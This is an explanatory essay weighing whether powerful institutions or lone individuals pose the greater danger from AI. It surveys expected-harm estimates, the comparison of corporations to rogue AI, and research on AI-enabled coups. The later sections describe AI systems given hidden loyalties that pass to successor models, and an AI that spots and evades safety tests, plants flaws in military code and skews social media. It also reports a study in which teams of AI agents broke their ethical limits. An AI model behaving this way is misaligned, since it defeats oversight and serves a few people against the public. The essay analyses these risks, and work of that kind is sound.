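# Are Powerful Institutions a Greater AI Danger Than Individuals, and How Can Their Selfishness Be Regulated?

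## The question and how to compare dangers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the craft of building machines that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software or proving theorems. Researchers who study its large-scale dangers disagree about where most of the danger lies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources into four: people who use AI to do harm on purpose, competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that slip out of human control. A dispute about the size of the actor cuts across these categories. Some people mostly fear a lone attacker with a powerful tool, while others mostly fear large companies and governments. These fears can call for opposite policies, because a rule that keeps powerful AI away from the public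 also leaves it with the companies and governments that the second group distrusts.

AI tools are already powerful. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic released a new frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. It can work on a loosely defined engineering problem for days and direct hundreds of subordinate AI agents, sometimes more than a thousand, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing it solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Anthropic warns that people could misuse such a model for wide-reaching cyberattacks or bioweapons, so the public version passes many questions on those subjects to weaker models, and organisations must apply for a version with looser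 safeguards. OpenAI is level with Anthropic on the scoreboard in Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), and each company is worth more than a trillion dollars. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public models on 3 December, though the companies behind those public models may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

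### The claim

The case against large organisations is that some companies, ministries and armies have the means to harm everyone and can keep the gains for themselves. On this view, a single person lacks the money, staff and time to do more than limited harm, and humanity as a whole behaves tolerably, since most people, most of the time, want neither a war nor a poisoned river.

FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, argues for the first and last parts of this by looking at who has the means to cause a catastrophe. The United States and Russia own almost 90% of all nuclear weapons. Around a hundred producers account for most carbon dioxide emissions. Very few companies can pay for the electricity and chips that the strongest AI models need. FJehn also cites Kallenborn and Ackerman, who searched for groups that both want to destroy humanity and could do it by direct attack, and found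 none. FJehn does not think the powerful want ruin either. In FJehn's view, they take the risk because it is profitable and their competitors take it too, and they keep the profits while everyone shares the possible losses. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, quotes a BBC article in which Luke Kemp, a researcher FJehn draws on, identifies the common source of such dangers as "secretive, unchecked, power".

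Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Owning a warhead doesn't make an institution likely to fire it, and the carbon figure counts emissions from fuel that customers burn as the producers' own. But institutions still have means of causing harm, such as arsenals and oilfields, that no private person has.

The part about humanity is less familiar, but the reasoning is simple. An organisation can leave outsiders to bear the harm it causes, whereas humanity has no outsiders except animals and people not yet born, so it bears most of the harm itself. This may not make humanity well behaved in practice, because it has no board or parliament and hardly ever decides anything as one body.

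### Terms

A *collective agent* is an organisation, such as a company or a state, that one can describe as having its own goals and making its own decisions. When a bank raises its overdraft fee, for example, a committee sets the fee, clerks who dislike it charge it anyway, and the policy outlasts all of them. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out limits to this description, since directors and employees will not do just anything to keep their company alive, and every company has to deal with rivals, governments and a public at least as clever as itself.

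*Collective selfishness* is an organisation's pursuit of its own gain at a cost to outsiders, whatever its members privately want. For example, an airline may run night flights over a town where half its own crews are trying to sleep. The town's lost sleep is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Law can make such selfishness more tempting. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2017) cites the seventeenth-century charters that capped an investor's loss at the sum invested. The cap drew money into risky voyages to Asia, but it also encouraged recklessness, because investors stood to gain more than they could lose.

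*Misalignment* is a gap between the goals an agent pursues and the interests of the people it affects or ought to serve. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, some will learn to hang up on difficult customers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term only for AI systems whose goals differ from what people intended, but the broader definition here fits a ministry or a firm just as well.

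*Power concentration* is a shift of control over important decisions to a few people whom others cannot check. A small example is a sports club whose treasurer also signs the cheques and picks the auditor. The treasurer may be honest, but the members can no longer verify this. Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as the extent to which an actor can get the outcomes it favours even when others resist.

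### Most likely, most harmful, hardest to stop

People who ask whether institutions or individuals are "more dangerous" may be asking which are more likely to cause harm, which could cause more harm, or which are harder to stop. The same actor can rank highest on one of these measures and lowest on another.

The most useful theory on likelihood concerns biological attacks. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. Powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones, but they have a better chance at each step, so if an attack happens, the culprit is probably a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

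A calculation with invented numbers shows how sharp the reversal can be. Suppose a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step and a weak actor has a 10% chance, there are a million weak actors for every strong one, and all of them try. If the task has seven steps, the strong actor's expected number of successes is almost five times that of the million weak actors combined. If it has six, the weak actors together can expect nearly twice as many successes as the strong one. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most. So it matters a great deal whether AI makes the hardest step easier or only speeds up the easy ones.

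It is less contested that states have, at least so far, had the greatest capacity to cause harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* recounts that the Soviet bioweapons programme developed agents with greater virulence and resistance to treatment. The paper reports no evidence that any state programme set out to make a weapon that could end humanity, but adds that the logic of deterrence could one day give a state reason to do so. Knowing how much damage a state could do therefore gives us little idea of how likely that damage is.

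Individuals and institutions are hard to stop for different reasons. A lone attacker is hard to find, but nobody lobbies on their behalf, and stopping them is usually simple once the police have a name. The search gets harder when more people have access to a dangerous technology. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that one of those people is enough to cause a disaster, and that this person may not be malicious, only less cautious than the rest. A large company or an army is easy to find but hard to overrule. FJehn's examples are the fossil fuel industry, which knew about global warming for decades and paid for misinformation campaigns, and the American nuclear chain of command, in which the president can order a strike without anyone else's consent.

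### Expected harm

The questions about likelihood and size fit into one formula:

expected harm = number of actors × chance that each tries × chance of success × damage

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same situation. The numbers in the following table are invented.

| | Actors | Chance each tries | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
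|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be mass killers | 100 | 100% | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Institutions | 10 | 1% | 20% | 100 million | 2 million |
| The same killers with better tools | 100 | 100% | 30% | 100,000 | 3 million |

In the first two rows, the killers are much more likely to cause a disaster, with one successful attack expected from them and a fiftieth of a disaster expected from the institutions. Yet the institutions account for twenty times as many expected deaths, because each of their disasters is a thousand times larger. In the last row, the killers' chance of success rises from 1% to 30%, and they account for more expected deaths than the institutions. The two groups are equal when that chance is 20%. The ranking changes only because more attacks succeed, since the institutions' figures and the number of deaths per attack stay the same.

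This is why the dispute depends so much on facts about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that advanced AI may, by default, raise the destructive capacity of both the most powerful and the general population. If they are right, the danger in every row increases, and the ranking depends on which increases faster.

The word "tries" suits a terrorist but not an oil company, which has no wish to warm the planet. For institutions, it has to mean something like "adopts a course of action that could end in the disaster". Even that definition fits some harms badly. Grey and Segerie use the term *systemic risks* for damage, such as mass unemployment, that emerges from many actors together without any of them intending it, and it is not obvious whose row these risks belong in.

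In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) applied a longer version of the formula to lone attackers and very small groups who might engineer a virus. It has six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die. In Righetti's baseline, about 89,000 people have the ability to make a virus. If AI coaching in laboratory work and planning enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, that number would rise elevenfold, to 981,000. Without new safeguards, the chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected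 deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Those are central estimates, and the ranges around them are very wide. For the scenario with AI, Righetti's 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with a median of 8,000 and a range almost as wide. The calculation multiplies uncertain parameters together, so their uncertainties compound. An estimate that spans a factor of 250 can support the view that the risk deserves attention, but it could not show whether that risk is greater than another with a similarly wide estimate.

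There is also no matching estimate for states, whose biological misuse Righetti leaves to a separate analysis. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the risk-chain model, think this imbalance is general. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes their complaint that the field's attention to the lone virus-maker leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". The danger from individuals may look large partly because more people have tried to measure it.

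### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a death today the same whether or not the world recovers afterwards. Grey and Segerie distinguish between *catastrophic* risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and *existential* risks, from which humanity could never regain its full potential. People can learn from a catastrophe and prepare for the next one, but they couldn't do so after an existential disaster, so some researchers prioritize existential risks even at low probabilities.

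A harm can be irreversible without causing extinction. Stead and Hobbs define *extreme* power concentration by three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group gain power, they use it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. In its first year, a regime that killed 100,000 people annually and could not be removed would kill one-twentieth as many people as an epidemic that killed two million. After twenty years the totals would be equal, and the regime would still be killing people. An estimate of annual deaths would leave out how long the regime lasts. It would therefore tend to understate the danger from institutions relative to individuals, since a lone attacker has no obvious way to entrench anything.

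Stead and Hobbs list the loss of political voice, economic standing and reliable information as harms, and a population could suffer all of these without anyone being killed. Including them in the formula requires a common unit, and choosing that unit is a moral judgement. Righetti converts only deaths into dollars, treating 12,000 extra expected deaths a year as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. It is much harder to put a value on the loss of one election, let alone all future ones.

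Finally, the formula counts only harm. A drug company or a government may save many lives in the same year that it endangers others, while a would-be mass killer offers no benefit to weigh against the damage. FJehn suggests that one could easily regard the US military as the largest single contributor to global risk. Someone who believes that American deterrence has prevented wars would want to count that benefit too.

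Institutions also reduce the danger from individuals, shown in the first row of the table. If an attacker's chance of success is 1% rather than 30%, that is partly because police forces watch for plots and AI companies restrict what their models will help with. FJehn acknowledges this, crediting decades of international spending on counter-terrorism with keeping small groups from getting the worst weapons. A measure that weakened every large organisation equally would reduce the danger from institutions, shown in the second row, but might well increase the danger from individuals.

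## The view that large organisations already act like rogue superhuman agents

The comparison between organisations and thinking machines is older than the computer. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by likening the state to an automaton, or self-moving machine. David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, takes up the image in his book *The Handover* and explains it to the journalist Helen Lewis in the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023). In Runciman's reading, Hobbes had watched wars of religion tear Europe apart and wanted a decision-making machine that took its input from people but had none of their passions. Runciman thinks such a machine was eventually built. New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2023), an unfriendly review of *The Handover*, quotes the book's description of states and corporations as "artificial versions of ourselves".

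Others came to the idea from computing and science fiction. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that a corporation meets a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, because it solves problems and decides how best to reach its goals. Runciman presented his version at an AI conference in a 2017 talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*. That December, two science fiction writers took up the theme within two weeks of each other. Charlie Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, argued that technology executives fear a ruthless machine because the companies they run already behave like one. Boing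 Boing (2017) reported Stross's talk and agreed with both writers.

### The case for the comparison

An organisation carries on as its members come and go. Stross quotes Stewart Kyd, an eighteenth-century lawyer who defined a corporation as many individuals united into one body with "perpetual succession", and asks his audience whether that sounds like a piece of software. In 1844 Britain began letting anyone register a company for a fee, instead of requiring a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

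Companies can in principle exist forever, but few last that long in practice. By Stross's own figures, a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20, largely because companies acquire one another. Many employees outlive their employer. States fit the description of an immortal organisation better than companies do.

Organisations can also do what no individual can. Runciman remarks that a person with a brilliant idea will not gain much power without a company. His example is Jeff Bezos, whose idea of selling books by post was about a century old, and whose real talent was for building Amazon. Even a mad president could start a nuclear war only because a large bureaucracy stands ready to carry out the order. Runciman argues that the four dangers that most worry students of human extinction (killer robots, climate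 change, nuclear war, and biological attack or accident) are all in the hands of states and corporations. That claim is too hasty for biological threats, because Righetti's estimates concern lone virus-makers and very small groups.

Stross separates a company's overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, from an implicit goal that all companies share, which is to bring in revenue. A company that fails at this goes bust or is absorbed by a bigger one, whatever its directors privately care about. Stross compares this with the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and which turns all the metal in the solar system into them. Chiang uses Elon Musk's version, an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thinks such a machine lacks *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether its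 course is a good idea. The people who run companies presumably have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disliked Chiang's essay but accepted this part of it. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), he observes that everyone who works at Facebook knows people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This is collective selfishness in the sense defined earlier, and it doesn't require any individual to be malicious.

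States pursue security in a similar way. Runciman describes China and America as playing a game of chicken with AI weapons, in which each side gains by convincing the other that it has fewer humans who might hesitate to carry out a threat. But the paperclip comparison doesn't fit companies or states exactly. Stross concedes that a real company has several agendas at once, including expanding into new markets and satisfying the wishes of whoever is in charge.

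The most troubling likeness is that large organisations can influence the rules meant to restrain them. Unlike a burglar, a car manufacturer can employ lobbyists to shape the laws that apply to it. Stross describes how the car industry paid for laws that favoured driving over buses and trams, and he counts about one and a quarter million road deaths a year among the side effects. He also credits governments with seat belts and crumple zones, so regulation can work, but he sees two ways for it to fail. One is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because most of the people who understand a complicated technology work for the companies that sell it. Stross's example is Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer who was then running the American telecommunications regulator. The other is that regulation can arrive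 too late. The European rule on website cookie notices took effect in 2011, about fifteen years after Stross thinks it would have been useful.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues more generally that the law has had to deal for centuries with harm from entities with superhuman capabilities, namely corporations and governments, and has changed in response to the actors it was trying to control.

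"Rogue" is still a stronger word than Runciman would use. He considers people lucky to live among these machines, because rule by individuals is inefficient, corrupt and dangerous. Modern states and companies have made people richer and healthier, and they have also fought the worst wars in history. He thinks the outcome depends on how people design the institutions.

### Organisations that already use AI

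A bolder form of the argument holds that organisations combining people with computers are already superintelligent. In the middle of the twentieth century, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis later argued that large organisations had always been hybrids of people and the information technology that coordinates them. The offices and armies of Wiener's day needed telephones and tabulating machines, and today's need databases and networks. Such a hybrid can know more, sense more and make more complex plans than any person. Hillis adds that it has its own goals, which depend partly on its members' goals but aren't identical to them.

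The description is accurate, but it doesn't justify the word "superintelligence". A supermarket chain that records millions of purchases a day knows more about shoppers than any shopkeeper ever did, but its deliberation is not superhuman. If the board meets once a month, a decision to close a store still takes a month. How far an organisation has become something new depends on which steps its software performs, and above all on whether people still make the decisions. In 2017 Stross identified the trend towards replacing people with software, saying that a company keeps a person in a job only for as long as that person does it more efficiently than a program would.

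### Katja Grace's argument from corporations

If companies really are superhuman agents with bad goals, then their history is evidence about how such agents behave. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses that history against the usual argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. She sets out the usual argument in three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are valuable.
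2. Those goals will probably be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals they intend, and it is easy to find goals that are useful for a while and deadly later.
3. Systems with such goals would take the future out of human hands, either by destroying humanity quickly or by gathering power and resources little by little.

Grace then replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Their goals diverge from human welfare, and maximising a company's revenue is the standard example of a goal that is useful now and deadly later. Nobody has a reliable procedure for giving a corporation better goals. Since a corporation can do far more than a person, by this reasoning it would gather power until it controls the future. A couple of parts don't apply to corporations, such as the claim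 that machine learning produces goals its designers never intended, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on them.

Corporations cause real trouble, but they haven't ruined the world, and hardly anyone expects them to. Yet this argument implies that they will. Philosophers say that such an argument *proves too much*: if the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion elsewhere, at least one step must be wrong or missing.

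Grace anticipates the replies that companies may be harmless because they consist of people who can rein them in, because they aren't clever enough, or because they aren't *coherent* enough, meaning that they don't pursue one consistent aim. Any of these could be correct. But then the argument about AI needs an extra premise, that AI systems won't have the same limitation, and somebody has to defend it.

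The argument depends heavily on that premise because agents vary in how coherently they pursue goals. Grace imagines a spectrum from an ordinary thermostat to a system so devoted to keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit that it funds research and builds a mining empire. Only agents near the far end have reason to seize everything, and Kuipers's textbook definition doesn't establish where a corporation falls on this spectrum.

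So the argument does not show that AI is safe, and Grace doesn't claim it does. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

### Governments are a harder test

Grace tests the argument on companies, which are tamer than states. Runciman points out that even the most powerful companies still have no army or currency. When Facebook announced a currency called Libra, the US Treasury stopped it. No government would let a company keep nuclear warheads, though some companies might well keep them if they could. Companies therefore behave well partly because of states, and their behaviour shows how a superhuman agent acts when a stronger one is watching.

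States have no such supervisor, and their record is more alarming. Several have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, which resembles the quick route in Grace's third step. Others have gathered enormous power over their own people, with disastrous results, which is more like the gradual route. Still, no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. Unlike companies, governments are also at least supposed to serve their citizens.

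States haven't destroyed the world either, which is strong evidence against the idea that superhuman agents with flawed goals bring ruin almost at once, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1% a year. Suppose nuclear arsenals carried a 1% chance each year of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving the first 80 years would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times, or about 45%, so our survival would be no great surprise. At 10% a year, the chance would be about one in 4,600. Yet even a 1% annual risk would be more likely than not to end in disaster over a few centuries. The record is also limited as evidence because nobody would be left to consult it if a state had destroyed everyone.

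Using governments instead of companies as the example therefore weakens Grace's objection but does not remove it. Anyone who thinks catastrophe from AI is nearly certain must still explain why eighty years of nuclear-armed states have not led to catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, rejects the comparison because he thinks companies fall far short of the AI he fears. He argues on Arbital that a company's advantage over an individual depends on the kind of work. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could, because thousands of people can work on the wings, the engines and the wiring at once. But a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010 could only have found its strongest player and perhaps helped that person a little, and it would still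 have lost to the world champion. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World", a team of people everywhere who voted on each move.

AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI risk to newcomers, explains the gap with three terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence* comes from combining many minds, and *quality superintelligence* from thinking better thoughts. Companies come closest to the collective kind. They fall short on speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, and on quality, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. One commenter on the article doubts that these limits are so firm, because ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, might imitate a greater one.

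The limit on speed follows from simple arithmetic. Part of any job can go to many people at once, and part has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before:

time = (sequential work + divisible work ÷ number of workers) ÷ speed of each worker

Suppose a job would take one person 100 days, 20 of them on steps that must be done in order. Ten people would need 28 days, and a thousand would need slightly more than 20. Even a million people couldn't finish in under 20 days, because hiring only shortens the work that can be divided. If the thousand workers each thought ten times faster, they would finish in about two days.

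Yudkowsky also denies that companies are especially shrewd. An outsider can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and he thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions like whether a product will ship on time. He suspects the forecasts would embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts to make a whole company think better tend to produce bureaucracy.

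The last objection is that employees' own interests limit what a company can do. Yudkowsky allows that tobacco companies have acted psychopathically towards outsiders, but says their employees would balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. Self-interest also discourages smaller crimes. A company might profit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged it would risk prison.

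These are good objections to calling companies superintelligent, but they do less to show that companies are harmless. Building an arsenal can be divided among many people, like designing an airliner, and neither requires the organisation to outthink its best employee. The point about refusal is also limited, because employees resist plans that would hurt themselves, whereas an externality by definition falls on somebody else. Tobacco workers, for example, went on making cigarettes that harmed smokers.

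### When software replaces the staff

Each of Yudkowsky's objections assumes that a company consists of people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company without people. He gives his sketch only a 25% chance of being roughly right, but it is useful for checking which objections depend on human staff.

Software can run faster than a brain, so an automated firm could shorten the sequential part of a job, which a human organisation cannot do by hiring more people. Patel imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing power for an AI chief executive, enough for millions of subjective hours of strategic planning.

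The Go example no longer holds either. Seven years after the date in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, Google's AlphaGo Zero became the best player in the world within days, as Chiang notes, by playing against itself. Google then had a better Go player than any it could hire. For work that depends on brilliance, the objection therefore holds only until an AI outperforms the best human at that task. This has happened in Go and is happening in parts of mathematics and physics, where frontier models now solve open problems.

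The ability to copy minds weakens the objection about shrewdness. A human company has only one best strategist, but an automated firm could put a copy of its best mind in every post. Patel pictures copies of the chief executive replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. He also draws on the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer was that people can't be copied, a limit that would not apply to a firm made of software. However, copies share blind spots, and a firm can still be wrong about its customers. Patel expects profit and loss to keep correcting such mistakes, but he warns that a firm that grows too large may lose touch with the market.

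The objection about refusal weakens most, and it matters most for selfish institutions. In Patel's firm, every employee works only for the company's bottom line. An AI worker has no health to protect and no prison sentence to fear. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, but the organisation that controls the training decides which ones. Replacing human staff with AI in an army or a ministry would affect far more than profits.

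AI agents that obey a firm's rules may still behave badly. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams that acted as a consultancy or a software company. Across 12 tasks, the teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at keeping to the ethical standards set for the models. The transcripts suggest that agents with a narrow piece of the job lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones. The difference remained when the researchers excluded cases in which an agent refused the task, so single agents' refusals don't fully explain it. The businesses were simulated, and the rate of misconduct in real ones could be quite different, but the experiment shows that dividing up work can weaken moral restraint even without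 human greed or fear.

Some of Yudkowsky's objections still apply to an automated firm. Its directors and owners are still people who don't want to be killed, which restrains the firm as long as they remain in control. They may struggle to keep that control because, as Patel notes, the AI managers would know everything about the firm while its shareholders knew as little as they do now. Rival companies and governments would also have AI, so the firm would face opponents of similar ability unless it got well ahead of them.

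### Which danger is "the real one"?

Chiang and Stross both used the comparison to play down the fear of AI itself. Chiang wrote that Silicon Valley had made a devil in its own image, and Stross compared belief in runaway AI to a religion. Alexander answers that a predicted thing's likeness to something familiar doesn't show that it will never exist. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but that doesn't make fusion power impossible. Stross also said in 2017 that he saw little evidence of self-directed AI coming soon, a view that is now outdated because models can work on their own for days.

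Arbital objects to the argument that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than corporations, which people have lived with for centuries. It also objects to calling corporations the real danger without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely. Even a sound case against corporations would not reduce the danger from AI, and the two dangers may well add to each other, because large companies are building the AI.

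The comparison is more useful as a guide to control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has worried that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* (Bowkis, 2025) offers states and large companies as counterexamples, since people do steer them, though imperfectly. But it adds that decent employees were not enough, and that people have managed this only by turning one powerful body against another, as when states impose sanctions or the European Union legislates against social media companies. If that is right, a company whose staff think at machine speed will need a regulator that can keep up, and Stross's example of the cookie notices is not encouraging.

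The comparison shows that an organisation can do great harm that few of its members want. It doesn't help rank the dangers, because it provides none of the numbers needed for the expected-harm formula.

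## The view that rulers and company heads could use AI to seize power

A president or chief executive who wants to do something monstrous needs others to carry it out, and they can refuse, stall, leak the plan or do the job badly. Some researchers fear that AI will remove this restraint by making their help unnecessary. A very small group, or one person at the head of a government or an AI company, could then stage an *AI-enabled coup*, a seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters.

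### Why even dictators need other people

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) lists the staff that every dictator needs: censors, propagandists, police officers, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats. Any of them may steal, lie or conspire. The most able are the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal but mediocre staff, so their states make foolish decisions and cope badly in a crisis. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off.

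Seizing power also takes cooperation. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a map of the subject on the web forum LessWrong, this is why scholars model coups as *coordination games*, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. A colonel, for example, has good reason to join a coup he expects to succeed and to stay out of one he expects to fail. The plotters therefore have to change many minds at about the same time. Democracies make this harder because people know which government is legitimate and can rally to it, many separate offices can block a decision, and soldiers and officials have professional norms about what they will not do. These defences all depend on the plotters needing a lot of human help.

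The plotters also have to keep their secret. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a tool that replaces accomplices would matter so much, even if it made no single step of the plot easier.

Rulers also need ordinary workers, because workers pay taxes and can strike. If software did most of the work, a government could fund itself from a few very profitable companies, much as some governments do from oil. *Extreme power concentration* notes that oil states usually have a poor political record. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence this way without anyone plotting to take it, whereas a coup would be deliberate and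 faster.

### Three ways to do without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

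Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei heads Anthropic, so he is one of the few people whose company might be the first to build such a system.

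The simplest of the three mechanisms, which need not be secret, is a workforce of AI systems that obey one leader. A head of state could press for military AI to put presidential orders above the law, and then replace soldiers with drones and robots controlled by that AI. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but think competition with other countries could rush their adoption. Civilian systems could do similar damage more slowly, because AI loyal to the leader could be used in government offices to watch, censor and target opponents until elections no longer threatened the leader. Once the new ruler was in place, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, since AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even replace the coup's supporters.

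Gunitsky describes how an autocrat could use AI to watch human subordinates instead of replacing them. This needs far less advanced technology. Software can flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings, and unlike an informant, it has no interests of its own. This would ease the trade-off between loyalty and competence, because a ruler who can watch talented people closely has less reason to appoint incompetent ones.

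The second mechanism is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve one person or group. The system would appear to respect the law while advancing their interests. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them. Governments or foreign enemies might plant such loyalties, but they worry most about leaders inside AI companies, especially those who have already replaced their staff with obedient AI. A chief executive could tell that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could then pass the loyalty on to its successor. A few compromised systems could in this way produce an entire disloyal workforce, without anyone having to recruit agents one at a time.

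The third mechanism is exclusive access, in which a few senior people in a company or government have better AI than anyone else. The AI needs no special loyalty to them, because it does what its users ask. They could use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and persuade people, building up their power until a coup became possible. Of these abilities, persuasion may arrive soonest. *Extreme power concentration* cites a British government study in which AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers.

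*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a shorter post about the report, compares this threat with the more familiar fear that AI will seize power for itself. In both scenarios people build superhuman AI that seizes power, but a misaligned AI acts for itself, while in a coup the AI acts for the small group that controls it. The post also suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start by taking over the leading AI country.

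### One path from first step to last

In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Alex Kastner imagines an American company, OpenBrain, whose AI already does most of its research. The company's chief executive wants to cure cancer and also likes being in control. He expects the government to take OpenBrain from him once it understands what the AI can do.

He has private access to a version of the AI that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. It helps him work out that he could make the company's other models secretly loyal to him if somebody turned off part of the monitoring. He already holds many of the permissions he needs, and he gets the rest from a few submissive employees, telling them that he is investigating spies. Copies of his AI then retrain the company's models. The next model appears to follow OpenBrain's published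 rules but serves him.

The government soon steps in and puts the company under an oversight committee. The chief executive loses his special access, but the committee takes its advice from an AI that works for him, and that AI trains its successor to do the same. The president then transfers the rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rivals are suspicious and insist on testing the AI, but it recognises the tests and evades detection. The armed forces ask it to develop software for autonomous weapons, and it leaves hidden flaws in the code. It also writes speeches for anyone who asks, but slightly better ones for the chief executive, and it tilts social media in his favour. A politician close to him wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser. He could now stage a military coup but doesn't need to. He fills the administration with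 his own people, and the president and Congress remain as ceremonial figures.

Power changes hands when the AI is retrained, before anything that looks like politics happens. Only a handful of people are involved, and none of the employees knows what the work is for. The committee, the rivals' audit and the Pentagon's checks all fail mainly because by then the AI is cleverer than anything the inspectors have.

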